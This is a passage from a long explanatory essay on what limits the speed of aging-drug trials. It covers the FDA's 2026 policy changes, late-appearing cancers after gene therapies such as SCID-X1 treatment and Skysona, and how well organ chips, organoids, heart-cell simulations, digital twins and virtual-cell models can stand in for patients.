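A trial with 100,000 people, the right dose and a known lag could therefore shorten the wait after recruitment from 8.3 years to a little over two. Most of that reduction comes from enrolling ten times as many people. Any harm that takes longer than two years to appear would still go undetected.

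### The FDA's changes of 2026

In 2026, the FDA announced several changes meant to bring drugs to patients sooner. Most remove repeated trials or shorten review. Only the statistical changes could reduce the time investigators spend waiting for deaths, and none of the changes affects the lag.

The most prominent change concerned the number of trials. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial (the kind that supports approval) plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two pivotal trials. Marty Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and gene therapies. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies or results from similar drugs.

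Since 1997, Congress had allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on one trial, and the agency was already doing so often. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites AgencyIQ figures showing that 66% of the new drugs the FDA's drug center approved in 2024 relied on one trial. Janet Woodcock, the agency's former drug director, supports the change. She told the Associated Press that it would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since drugs for cancer and rare diseases could already be approved on one trial (The Independent, *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, 2026). The change could therefore affect aging drugs, which would be for the largest group of patients.

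How much time a company saves by dropping a second pivotal trial depends on when it would have run the two trials. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, estimates that a second trial can add two to four years and cost $50 million to $500 million. But if the company would have run both at the same time, dropping one saves money and requires fewer volunteers but saves hardly any time.

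Prasad and Makary acknowledge that the second trial was meant to screen out useless drugs, which have a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argue that companies no longer test inert substances, because modern biology gives good reason, before phase 3 begins, to expect a drug to work.

The reply is stronger in some fields than in others. If half of the drugs entering phase 3 work and each trial has 90% power, fewer than 3% of the drugs that pass one trial are useless. If only one drug in ten works, 20% of those that pass one trial are useless, and requiring them to pass a second would bring that below 1%. Aging looks more like the second case, because no drug has yet been shown to slow it in people.

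One large trial can provide the same protection against chance as two smaller ones. A single trial needs about 1,630 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 with a 6 in 10,000 chance of a false positive, slightly fewer than the total for two trials with 844 deaths each. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that many of the heart trials he had worked on were large enough to meet essentially the same statistical standard. His main worry was that a short journal article left too much unexplained.

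Other critics objected to the policy itself. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said in BioSpace's *It's Official* that he had worked on drugs with a great first study and a weaker second one. This happens because a trial that meets a strict threshold for success has often had some luck, as early stopping shows. Deva Puranam, a former quality executive at the drug company Viatris, warned in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that the FDA could mistake outliers for breakthroughs. He would accept a single trial if it were larger and more rigorous. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer center for years, said the change was one of his reasons for leaving.

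Aging drugs may not qualify for the default. Prasad and Makary reserve the right to ask for more trials if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action" or if the outcome is short-term or a surrogate. Metformin and rapamycin each act on many processes, and an aging clock is an unvalidated surrogate.

The statistical changes began in January 2026 with draft guidance on Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, an estimate made before the trial of how likely different effects are, and updates it with the results. If earlier trials of a similar drug provide as much information as 200 deaths and point to the same effect, the new trial needs roughly 200 fewer deaths. That would shorten the trial of 10,000 people by about 1.1 years.

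This does shorten follow-up, but the first aging drug would have no earlier trials to borrow from. A sceptical prior makes the trial longer. A company could get a favorable result by choosing a favorable prior, so the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, asks companies to agree on the prior and the criteria for success with the agency at the design stage.

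The same draft allows a looser significance threshold in some circumstances. Moving from a one-sided 2.5% to 5% would reduce the number of deaths needed from 844 to about 690. But the FDA may demand a stricter threshold when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, which again is the more likely outcome for aging.

The draft gives companies little encouragement to use surrogates, the one change that could remove years of follow-up. In it, the FDA prefers survival or outcomes that patients can feel whenever measuring them is feasible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests this could signal a broader shift on accelerated approval.

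The FDA also revised its draft guidance on master protocols, the shared frameworks used in platform trials, according to AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026). This may be the year's most useful draft for aging trials, though it drew far less attention than the one-trial default.

The real-time pilots address the delay between when trial data are recorded and when the FDA sees them. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency announced two trials whose results it would see as they happened. AstraZeneca is running a phase 2 trial in a type of lymphoma, and Amgen is running a phase 1b trial in lung cancer. Makary said that FDA staff could see a fever or a shrinking tumour at once, instead of waiting for the company to collect, clean and submit its records.

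He presented this as a challenge to the idea that a new drug must take 10 to 12 years. The approach can remove at most the handover between phases and part of the final review, for which the FDA normally allows ten months, or six for priority drugs. An aging trial would still have to wait for people to die. The approach also conflicts somewhat with the June draft, which lists keeping interim results confidential as a mark of a well-run trial. That matters little in two small early trials, but it would matter in phase 3, where a leak could lead participants to drop out or switch treatments.

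A larger change may follow. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* that in October the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, offered funding for faster trials and was considering ending the traditional system of phases. Abolishing the phases would remove the gaps between them but would not shorten the lag.

### After Makary

Prasad left the FDA at the end of April 2026, and Makary resigned in May. Gibson Dunn had warned that the agency could at any time reverse a policy announced in a journal, without a formal process. A department spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that work on the reforms would continue (*Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*).

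The new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then wrote to a member of Congress that two other papers by Makary and Prasad, the agency's former leaders, were not FDA policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. He didn't address the one-trial article, but it would be hard to explain why that article should count as policy when the others don't.

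The idea survived in the June draft, which the FDA issued after Makary had left. Under the draft, a company can rely on one trial if it also has strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials in a related disease. If the trial is "highly persuasive", weaker confirmation from the drug's early-phase studies may be enough. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes a single trial the default. Arnold & Porter argues that it does, as does Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* finds no explicit endorsement of a single-trial default and expects individual review divisions to keep much of their discretion. The second reading fits the text better, since the FDA commits only to weighing a long list of factors case by case.

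The FDA's leadership has since changed again. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas resigned, effective 4 December. Sara Brenner takes over as acting commissioner, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term. She inherits a draft that the agency can finalize, rewrite or leave alone, and even a final version would not bind the agency.

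The FDA had three leaders in 2026 alone, so a company that starts an eight-year aging trial based on the June draft can't know what the agency will ask for when the result arrives. The risk that requirements will change is tolerable for a company with a two-year cancer trial because the wait is much shorter.

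## Gene therapy: harms that appeared years later

Most vaccine harms appear within weeks, but the leukemias caused by some gene therapies appeared years after a single treatment, in one case about 14 years later. A trial can miss a harm because it is rare or because it appears late. More money can pay for a larger trial that is more likely to detect rare harms, but it can't shorten the wait for late ones.

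In CAR-T therapy, doctors alter a patient's own T cells, a kind of immune cell, to attack a cancer. Very occasionally, the altered cells seem to start a new cancer. By the end of 2023, the FDA had received 22 reports of T-cell cancers after more than 27,000 treatments in the United States. In the cases with good records, the new cancer had appeared within 19 months. At the reported rate, a trial would need about 3,700 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but it wouldn't need to last long.

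To see how a late harm differs, suppose that a share p of patients will eventually be harmed, and that a fraction F(t) of those cases appears within t years. The chance that a trial of n people records at least one case by then is

1 − (1 − p·F(t))ⁿ

Because the delay before harm appears varies from patient to patient, a very large trial can detect the earliest cases. It will still understate how common the harm will become, because F(t), the fraction of eventual cases that have appeared by time t, increases only with longer follow-up, not with the number of patients enrolled (n).

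### Leukemia in children cured of an immune deficiency

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) inherit a faulty copy of IL2RG, a gene that immune cells need to respond to growth signals. They are born without T cells, and infections usually kill them in their first year. A bone marrow transplant from a matched sibling saves more than 90% of children with such immune deficiencies, but fewer than 20% have a matched sibling.

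In 1999 doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris began treating these boys with their own bone marrow stem cells. They used a modified mouse leukemia virus to carry a working copy of IL2RG into the cells, then returned the cells to the boys. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London soon started a similar trial. Doctors saw no significant safety problem in the first five Paris patients over 30 months, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. Between late 2002 and early 2003 they reported leukemia in two French patients, and the French authorities suspended the trials.

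The number of reported leukemias kept rising. *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies* (2016) reports five among the 20 boys treated in the two cities, all between two and five years after treatment. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* (Blanco, Izotova and colleagues, 2020) reports six, between two and 14 years after treatment. One of the six boys died of the leukemia, and chemotherapy worked in the other five. Eighteen of the 20 boys were still alive.

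Doctors missed the risk of leukemia at first mainly because no patient had developed it yet. The small size of the trials mattered less, because leukemia eventually affected 30% of patients.

The virus inserts its genetic material permanently into a cell's DNA. The insertions occur more often near active genes, not at random as researchers had expected. The inserted material has an enhancer at each end, a piece of DNA that increases the activity of genes around it, sometimes from a distance. In four boys, the virus had inserted itself in or just upstream of LMO2, a gene that can cause leukemia when it is active in the wrong cells. *LMO2 at 25 years* notes that all four insertions lay outside the part of the gene that codes for the protein. The protein was therefore normal, but the cells made it when they shouldn't have. Each child received millions of altered cells with insertions in different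 places, so at least one dangerous insertion was quite likely.

Cancer required further mutations besides the bad insertion, which probably explains much of the delay. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2 Are Predictive of the Leukemias* presents evidence for this requirement from mice. The London patient's leukemia had several such mutations, including the loss of a gene that suppresses tumours, according to *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*. The affected cell had to divide and pick up these changes by chance, so nobody could predict when cancer would develop.

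Doctors also used this type of virus to treat ADA-SCID, a related immune deficiency with a different faulty gene. The insertions fell near LMO2 there too, but by 2020 no patient had developed leukemia. Blanco and colleagues discuss possible reasons, such as the chemotherapy these patients received beforehand. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* (2024) described a child with ADA-SCID who developed leukemia 4.7 years after treatment, in cells that carried the vector. Routine check-ups up to four and a half years after treatment had found nothing wrong. The case shows that 20 years of reassuring results had not ruled out the risk of leukemia, though a single case doesn't show that the risk is as high as in SCID-X1.

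### Safer vectors and Skysona

Researchers responded by redesigning the vector, the modified virus that carries the gene, to remove the viral enhancers and control the new gene with a weaker human promoter, the DNA sequence that switches a gene on. *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy*, a 2023 review, reports no leukemia in nine SCID-X1 patients who received such a vector. If the risk were still 30%, the chance that none of the nine would develop leukemia would be only 4%, so the redesign very probably helped. However, that chance would be 39% if the risk had fallen to 10%, and some of the patients may not have reached the age at which a late case would appear.

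Elivaldogene autotemcel, sold as Skysona, was a harder test of the new designs. It treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and often disables or kills boys within a few years. Doctors take a boy's blood stem cells, add a working gene with a vector derived from HIV, give him chemotherapy and return the cells. In 2017 Florian Eichler and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 17 boys, half of whom had been followed for more than 29 months. They found no line of altered cells growing out of control and no tendency for the vector to insert itself near known cancer genes.

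The first blood cancer was discovered in 2021, about eight years after the trials began. By September 2022, three of the 67 boys in the trials had developed one, and the FDA approved Skysona that month with a prominent warning. In 2024 Christine Duncan and colleagues reported seven cases in the same journal, diagnosed 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. One boy died after a transplant to treat his cancer. The FDA announced an investigation that November. By August 2025, ten of the 67 boys (15%) had developed a blood cancer, and the agency had restricted Skysona to boys who have no matched donor for a transplant.

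Only one of those cases appeared within two years. A trial with ten times as many boys might have recorded about ten by then, enough to reveal the danger. But the apparent risk would still have been 1.5%, a tenth of the 2025 figure, and doctors might well have accepted it.

Skysona's vector lacked the old enhancers at its ends, but its designers had put a strong viral switch in the middle to make the new gene active enough. In five of the six boys whose cells Duncan's group could analyse, the vector had landed at MECOM, another gene that can cause leukemia. In hindsight, this was the same kind of hazard researchers had identified in the SCID-X1 patients.

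A more intelligent designer might have recognised the danger in advance and chosen a weaker switch. This case is the best evidence here for the view that better design removes the need for long follow-up. The SCID-X1 trials support that view less well. Researchers in 1999 knew that an inserted virus could in theory activate a cancer gene, but they had little basis for estimating how often it would until they saw what happened to the patients. A better design can remove a hazard that is already understood, but doctors still have to monitor patients to find out whether another remains.

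Researchers can sometimes get an early warning of cancer by testing blood for a growing family of cells that share one insertion. But most of the boys given Skysona had cells with insertions at MECOM, and most have not developed cancer, so an insertion there is a poor surrogate for the disease.

### Why follow-up can last 15 years

FDA guidance from 2020 recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for gene therapies that insert DNA into the patient's chromosomes or edit the genome. A cell keeps an inserted gene for life and passes it to all its descendants, any of which may acquire the further mutations that lead to cancer. Doctors should examine patients at least once a year for the first five years, after which a yearly telephone call or questionnaire may be enough.

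The agency had already recommended 15 years of follow-up in 2006, long before the latest SCID-X1 leukemia appeared. Follow-up of that length would only just have included that case, and would miss a cancer that appeared in year 20.

Follow-up doesn't have to delay access. Skysona went on sale while doctors were still watching the boys in its trials, so families had to decide whether to use it without the later results. Fifteen years is also a long time for a small company to keep track of its patients. Private investors bought Skysona's maker, bluebird bio, in 2025 after it ran short of money.

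### ER-100 and partial reprogramming

Partial reprogramming, the gene therapy most closely linked to aging, is much newer. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming uses some or all of these genes, but only for a limited time, so that a nerve cell, for example, remains a nerve cell.

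Researchers worry about cancer because of experiments in mice. In 2013 María Abad and colleagues reported in *Nature* that mice with all four genes switched on grew teratomas, tumours containing a mixture of tissues, in several organs. In 2014 Kotaro Ohnishi and colleagues found that switching the genes on for seven days and then off was enough to cause tumours in the kidney and elsewhere. These tumours were made of cells that had only partly reverted to a stem-cell-like state.

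Shorter pulses looked safer. In 2016 Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues switched the four genes on for two days a week in mice with a premature aging disease. The mice lived about a third longer, and the researchers reported no teratomas. In 2020 Yuancheng Lu, David Sinclair and colleagues left out MYC, the gene most strongly linked to cancer of the four. Mice with the other three genes switched on for ten months or more had no more tumours than untreated mice.

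That is encouraging, but leaving out MYC doesn't prove the treatment safe. OCT4, one of the remaining three genes, caused abnormal growths in the gut and skin of mice when Konrad Hochedlinger and colleagues switched it on alone in 2005. The growths depended on the gene staying on. An experiment with a few dozen mice also can't rule out a risk of a few percent.

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, uses the same three genes (OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4) in its gene therapy ER-100. In January 2026, the FDA cleared ER-100 for a first human trial, according to Life Biosciences (2026). Doctors inject the genes into one eye to treat glaucoma or NAION, a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. The patient then takes the antibiotic doxycycline for 56 days. The drug switches the genes on, and they switch off when the patient stops taking it.

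The company's chief scientist, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, said in Lifespan News' *First Human Cellular Reprogramming Trial Cleared by the FDA* that a cell cannot go all the way back to a stem cell without MYC. She said mice had tolerated more than three months of continuous activity. But the tumours in Ohnishi's experiment came from cells that had gone back only partway, so stopping short of a stem cell isn't automatically safe.

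*Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* should have its main safety results in April 2027 and finish in February 2032. The trial will enrol up to 18 people and follow them for up to five years, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It excludes anyone who has had cancer in the past five years, except for one common type of skin cancer. Researchers treat the first person at each new dose 28 days before the next two, to catch any harm that appears quickly.

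On 8 October, Life Biosciences (2026) reported results for the first three participants, who all had glaucoma and received the lower dose. None had a serious adverse event in the first 56 days, and the board monitoring the trial recommended moving to the higher dose. Two of the three did better on a test of their field of vision. There was no control group, and results on this test vary from day to day, so the improvement may not be real.

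A group of three people is likely to reveal only a very common harm. If a treatment harmed 63% of patients within 56 days, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three were unharmed at that point. With all 18 participants, there would be the same chance of missing a harm that affected 15% of patients, which is also the share of boys who developed blood cancer after Skysona.

ER-100 uses a safer delivery method. Its vector, an adeno-associated virus, mostly leaves the genes it carries outside the chromosomes, and the FDA recommends up to five years of follow-up for such vectors instead of 15. That recommendation reflects what researchers know about the virus, but they have no comparable experience with ER-100's three genes in people.

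The drug-controlled switch limits how long the genes are active, but turning it off would not reverse a cancer that had acquired its own mutations. The injected genes may also persist in nerve cells for years, so a participant who took doxycycline for an infection in 2030 might reactivate them.

The eye is a sensible place to start. Matt Kaeberlein, co-founder of the preventative medicine company Optispan, said in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) that side effects there are less likely to threaten a patient's life. But the nerve cells that ER-100 targets don't divide, and cancer usually starts in cells that do. Five years without harm in the eye would therefore be little evidence about the cancer risk in the liver, gut or bone marrow, which a whole-body treatment would have to reach.

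### Who should take the risk first

For the boys with SCID-X1, gene therapy was a good choice despite the leukemias. Without treatment they would almost certainly have died, and transplants from donors other than a matched sibling saved only about 60% to 75% of children with such deficiencies at the time. In the gene therapy trials, 90% survived. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, but a family with no matched donor could reasonably have chosen gene therapy even if it had known about the 30% risk of leukemia.

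Age has a similar effect, because a late harm takes fewer years from someone who has fewer left. Suppose a treatment cuts the death rate by a fifth for life, but 15% of the people still alive ten years later die at that point from a cancer it caused. With the usual Gompertz rise and a 2% yearly risk of death at 70, the average effects are:

| Age at treatment | Life gained before counting the cancers | Life lost to the cancers | Still alive at ten years |
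| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 28 months | 52 months | 97% |
| 70 | 21 months | 16 months | 77% |
| 90 | 11 months | 6 weeks | 23% |

The same treatment would shorten a 45-year-old's life by two years on average and lengthen a 90-year-old's by most of a year. Waiting is also much more dangerous for the old. Over ten years without the treatment, about 4% of 45-year-olds would die, compared with 27% of 70-year-olds and 84% of 90-year-olds. There is a strong case for letting very old people try a promising therapy long before it has a 15-year record, provided they understand that it doesn't have one.

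Their experience would be of limited use to younger people, though. Fewer than a quarter of the 90-year-olds would live long enough to develop the cancer, and many would get other cancers anyway, which would make the extra ones hard to spot. People around 70 would provide better evidence, since most would still be alive after ten years.

Healthy people in midlife have little to gain from being among the first treated. Their risk of dying while they wait is low, and they may lose little of the benefit by starting later, as mice first given rapamycin in old age kept most of the benefit. A 45-year-old who waited for a 15-year safety record would be 60 when it was complete, five years younger than the youngest people TAME planned to enrol.

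## Organ chips, organoids and simulated patients

A 45-year-old would not have to wait for a 15-year safety record if a computer could produce the same information overnight. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil bases his dates for longevity escape velocity on having simulators by the end of the 2020s that generate "some key safety and efficacy data in hours". *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, another extract from the book, describes AI modelling increasingly large systems, from proteins to cells, tissues and whole organs. In an article for *The Economist*, quoted by the economics site Econlib, he added the whole body to this list. He wrote that simulation would then replace clinical trials altogether, but conceded that this needs much more laboratory research first.

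Kurzweil also acknowledges the main danger: a simulation could omit a relevant medical fact and make a harmful drug appear safe. He replies that simulated trials can include far more patients than real ones, with many more combinations of age, illness and other drugs. But extra simulated patients reduce only random error. If a model of torcetrapib had left out the drug's effect on blood pressure, adding even a million simulated patients would not have revealed it.

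Living human tissue in the laboratory is a less ambitious substitute for patients, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly.

### The Liver-Chip

An organoid is a small three-dimensional culture of human cells that reproduces part of an organ's structure and function. An organ chip is a device with tiny fluid channels lined with living human cells, according to the Wyss Institute's *Human Organs-on-Chips* (2014). The cells in an organoid largely arrange themselves, while a chip's builders place each type of cell and control the flow of fluid.

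Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested whether a chip could identify drugs that damage the liver. Many of the researchers work for Emulate, which makes the chip. The chip has two channels separated by a porous membrane. The upper channel holds the liver's main working cells, and the lower one holds three supporting types, including the liver's resident immune cells. The researchers ran each drug through the chips for a week and looked for a fall in albumin (a protein the liver makes), a rise in an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver damage, and visible injury to the cells. They tested 27 drugs on 870 chips in 20 weeks, and the staff who gave the drugs and analysed the results did not know which drug was which.

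An industry consortium had recommended 18 of the drugs, including seven pairs of similar molecules in which one damages the liver and the other does so less or not at all. The researchers replaced one drug they couldn't buy with another, and added eight that had harmed patients' livers despite passing animal tests. They left out pemoline, which the consortium had also recommended, because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that the chip probably couldn't reproduce.

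According to the study's summary, the chip flagged 87% of the harmful drugs (its sensitivity) and cleared 100% of the safe ones (its specificity). These figures cover only the 18 of the 27 drugs that were tested on cells from two donors.

| Analysis | Harmful drugs flagged | Safe drugs cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 drugs, two donors, cut-off from earlier research | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 |
| 18 drugs, two donors, corrected for protein binding, new cut-off | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
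| 27 drugs, one donor, same correction and cut-off | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 |

The correction reasonably allows for the part of a drug that sticks to proteins in the blood and has no effect. But the researchers chose the new cut-off after the experiment, to catch as many harmful drugs as possible without a false alarm, so 87% is probably too optimistic for new drugs. The specificity is even less certain, because a chip that wrongly flagged half of all safe drugs would still clear three safe drugs in a row one time in eight.

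Ewart and colleagues also write that a drug flagged by the chip has a roughly 87% probability of harming people. This confuses the share of harmful drugs that the chip flags with the share of flagged drugs that are harmful. If one candidate drug in ten were harmful, and the chip flagged 87% of the harmful drugs and 10% of the safe ones, then among 1,000 candidates it would flag 87 harmful drugs and 90 safe ones. Only about half of the flagged drugs would be harmful.

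The choice of drugs limits the comparison with animals too. Every harmful drug in the set had reached human trials after animal testing, so the study shows that the chip can catch dangers that animal tests let through. It can't show how many dangers the chip would miss that animal tests catch. This is a good reason to use the chip alongside animals, but weak evidence for replacing them. (The comparison with spheroids, simpler balls of liver cells, is unfair for a similar reason, because spheroids were already known to do badly on the eight added drugs.)

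Shinozawa and colleagues ran a much larger test with liver organoids. *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances* reports that the test had a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.9% across 238 marketed drugs. Because it covered so many drugs, its specificity is a much more reliable estimate than Emulate's 100%.

Emulate's later tests have mostly checked whether the chip's results are repeatable. Ewart (2026), in *Evolution of Organ-on-a-Chip Technology*, reported that an outside laboratory had also found clozapine, an antipsychotic, toxic to the chip's liver cells. She wrote that users still mention reproducibility, reliability and the number of chips per experiment as obstacles. Emulate has since sent the FDA results from three laboratories, with cells from three donors, according to Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances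 Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool* (2026). Repeatable results are necessary, but they could still be wrong in every laboratory.

Chips could save a lot of time by keeping bad drugs out of human trials. Ewart and colleagues estimate that liver damage causes 13% of safety-related trial failures, so a chip that caught 87% of those cases would prevent about one safety failure in nine. A company that avoids a failed trial can start the next one sooner, but the trial of a drug that works would take as long as before.

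### Why organoids are young

Many organoids start from an adult's skin or blood cells, which researchers turn back into stem cells using the genes that Yamanaka and Takahashi identified. This resets the cells' age. *Cellular Models of Aging and Senescence* reports that Horvath's clock returns to about zero and that telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, regain their embryonic length. Cells grown from these stem cells also remain immature. Neurons made this way most resemble brain tissue from 8 to 24 weeks after conception, according to *Utilizing induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs) to understand the actions of estrogens*. A brain organoid made from an 80-year-old's cells therefore has that person's genes, but its cells are much like a fetus's, so it is a poor starting point for testing an anti-aging drug.

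Researchers have tried several ways to make the cells older. *Aging in iPS cells* (Miller and Studer, 2014) describes using progerin, the faulty protein behind Hutchinson-Gilford progeria, a disease that makes children appear to age very fast. In cells from Parkinson's patients, progerin brought out features of Parkinson's that had been missing. *Age Is Relative* describes shortening the telomeres. *From Brain Organoids to Networking Assembloids* adds oxidative stress, inflammatory molecules and radiation, and says it is unclear which of them best reproduces aging.

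Each method imitates only part of aging, so a drug that protects cells from progerin may do little for people who have hardly any of it. Researchers can at least compare artificially aged cells with tissue from old people, which wouldn't take long. They can also let an organoid age by itself, but that takes 60 weeks or more.

A better shortcut is to use cells that are already old. Converting a skin cell directly into a neuron, without the stem cell stage, preserves many signs of the donor's age. The Liver-Chip also avoids the reset because it uses cells taken from donors' livers. But such cells show only the aging that has happened so far, so they can't show how a drug would affect the next 20 years. They also may not last long. In the Liver-Chip, the activity of several important liver genes had fallen by the seventh day.

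Organoids and single-organ chips also lack most of the body. They have no heart pumping blood through them and no adrenal gland, so neither could have shown that torcetrapib raises blood pressure and aldosterone. Most have few or no immune cells, and they haven't been exposed to decades of meals, infections and medicines. Engineers can connect several chips so that the organs exchange signals, which would reveal some of these effects, but the cells would still respond at their own speed, as Kelly argued.

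### A heart cell that runs on a computer

A simulation can avoid that limit if researchers understand the mechanism well enough to express it in equations. The heart's electrical signal is one of the best examples. Charged atoms flow through channels in a heart cell's membrane to trigger each beat, and the cell must reset before the next one. Some drugs block these channels and delay the reset, which can cause a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes.

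In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017) tested 62 drugs on simulated heart cells. They started from a model based on data from more than 140 human hearts, varied the strength of nine electrical currents to reflect differences between people, and kept the 1,213 versions that behaved like healthy cells. For each drug, they took laboratory measurements of how strongly it blocked up to seven channels, weakened the simulated currents to match, and ran 150 heartbeats. They classed a drug as risky if any cell failed to reset properly at doses up to 100 times the normal maximum.

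The model flagged 32 of the 37 drugs with a known or possible risk and cleared 23 of the 25 with none, an accuracy of 89%. It flagged all 24 drugs in the highest risk category. Its two false alarms, lidocaine and mexiletine, came only at the highest dose. An earlier test of 64 drugs in rabbit hearts had an accuracy of 75%, but the drugs were not all the same, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

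The model flagged flecainide, one of the drugs that increased deaths in CAST. But it might not have prevented those deaths, because Passini and colleagues simulated single cells from healthy hearts, whereas the CAST patients had survived heart attacks. The scar tissue left by a heart attack can make the electrical signal travel in a circle, which a model of a single cell can't show.

The model still does what Kurzweil described, for one kind of harm. It works because the harm follows soon after the drug blocks the channels, and laboratories can measure the blocking directly. Doctors had already recorded which of dozens of drugs disturbed the heart's rhythm, so the researchers could check their predictions without waiting. None of these conditions holds for a new drug's effect on how long people live.

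### Digital twins

In clinical trials, a digital twin is a prediction of how a particular patient would do without the new treatment. Researchers train a model on the records of earlier patients and give it each participant's measurements from the start of the trial. They then compare each participant's outcome with the model's prediction.

Digital twins let investigators use fewer controls. For example, a trial might compare the average score of 500 people on a drug with that of 500 on placebo. If the twins' predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual scores, the trial needs only 300 people on placebo for the same precision. That saves money and perhaps some recruitment time. The saving is usually smaller in a trial that counts deaths, because its precision depends mostly on the number of deaths.

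A twin doesn't shorten follow-up, because the people taking the drug still have to go through the treatment lag. Removing the real controls altogether would also be risky, because people who volunteer for trials tend to be healthier than average. If the twins predicted a yearly death rate of 2% and the volunteers would have died at a rate of 1.6% without the drug, a drug with no effect would appear to have a hazard ratio of 0.8.

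A fully simulated trial has to predict what happens to the treated patients too. *Accelerating Digitalization in Healthcare with the InSilicoTrials Cloud-Based Platform* describes simulated trials in multiple sclerosis and prostate cancer. Researchers can use such simulations to choose a dose or plan a trial of a treatment they already understand. With a new drug, they would have to supply the drug's effect, which is what the trial is supposed to measure.

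### Virtual cells

Virtual-cell models are meant to supply that missing effect. Developers train them on measurements from millions of individual cells, hoping to predict how a cell will respond to a change nobody has tried. So far, researchers have mostly tested the models on changes to genes.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. In one test, the models had to predict how cells would respond when two genes became more active at once. They could learn from 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the researchers tested them on 62 other pairs. The simplest rival just added the two separate effects together:

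ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y₀ is each gene's activity in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are the activities after changing gene A or gene B alone. All seven models made larger errors than this sum.

The sum is hard to beat because most effects add up, and only about 4% of the responses clearly departed from it. A model is most useful for finding those exceptions, but none of the seven models found them better than a rule that predicted no change. The LEV Foundation faces a similar problem when it combines treatments in mice, since it needs to know which combinations do better or worse than the sum of their separate effects.

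Other tests in 2025 had similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia, who work at Pfizer, also beat the leading models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* compared three well-known models with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the models and the averages did about equally well. The evidence in 2026 is less one-sided. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that several newer tests measure success differently and find cases where the large models do better, and it says that "the jury is still out".

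These results don't prove that virtual cells can't work. The seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Their most accurate method was a simple model trained on earlier gene-change experiments in a different cell type. This suggests that the models are limited more by a shortage of the right experimental data than by computing power, which supports Kurzweil's concession about laboratory research. An AI that ran many such experiments at once could fill the gap fairly quickly, since each one takes days or weeks. Even a perfect virtual cell would be several steps short of the simulated body that Kurzweil needs.

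### What the FDA accepts in place of animals

According to Econlib, Kurzweil overlooks the FDA's power, and his simulated trials will happen only if the agency backs off. Regulation loosened in one respect in December 2022, when the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 removed the legal requirement to test drugs in animals before human trials and allowed companies to use cell tests, organ chips or computer models instead.

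The FDA is changing its own rules to match. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies with "nonclinical" ones, a term that also covers chips and simulations. The rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it, according to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). Draft guidance from March says the FDA may consider a method even without formal validation, if it suits the question being studied. The agency still expects animal studies to matter when several organs interact to cause harm.

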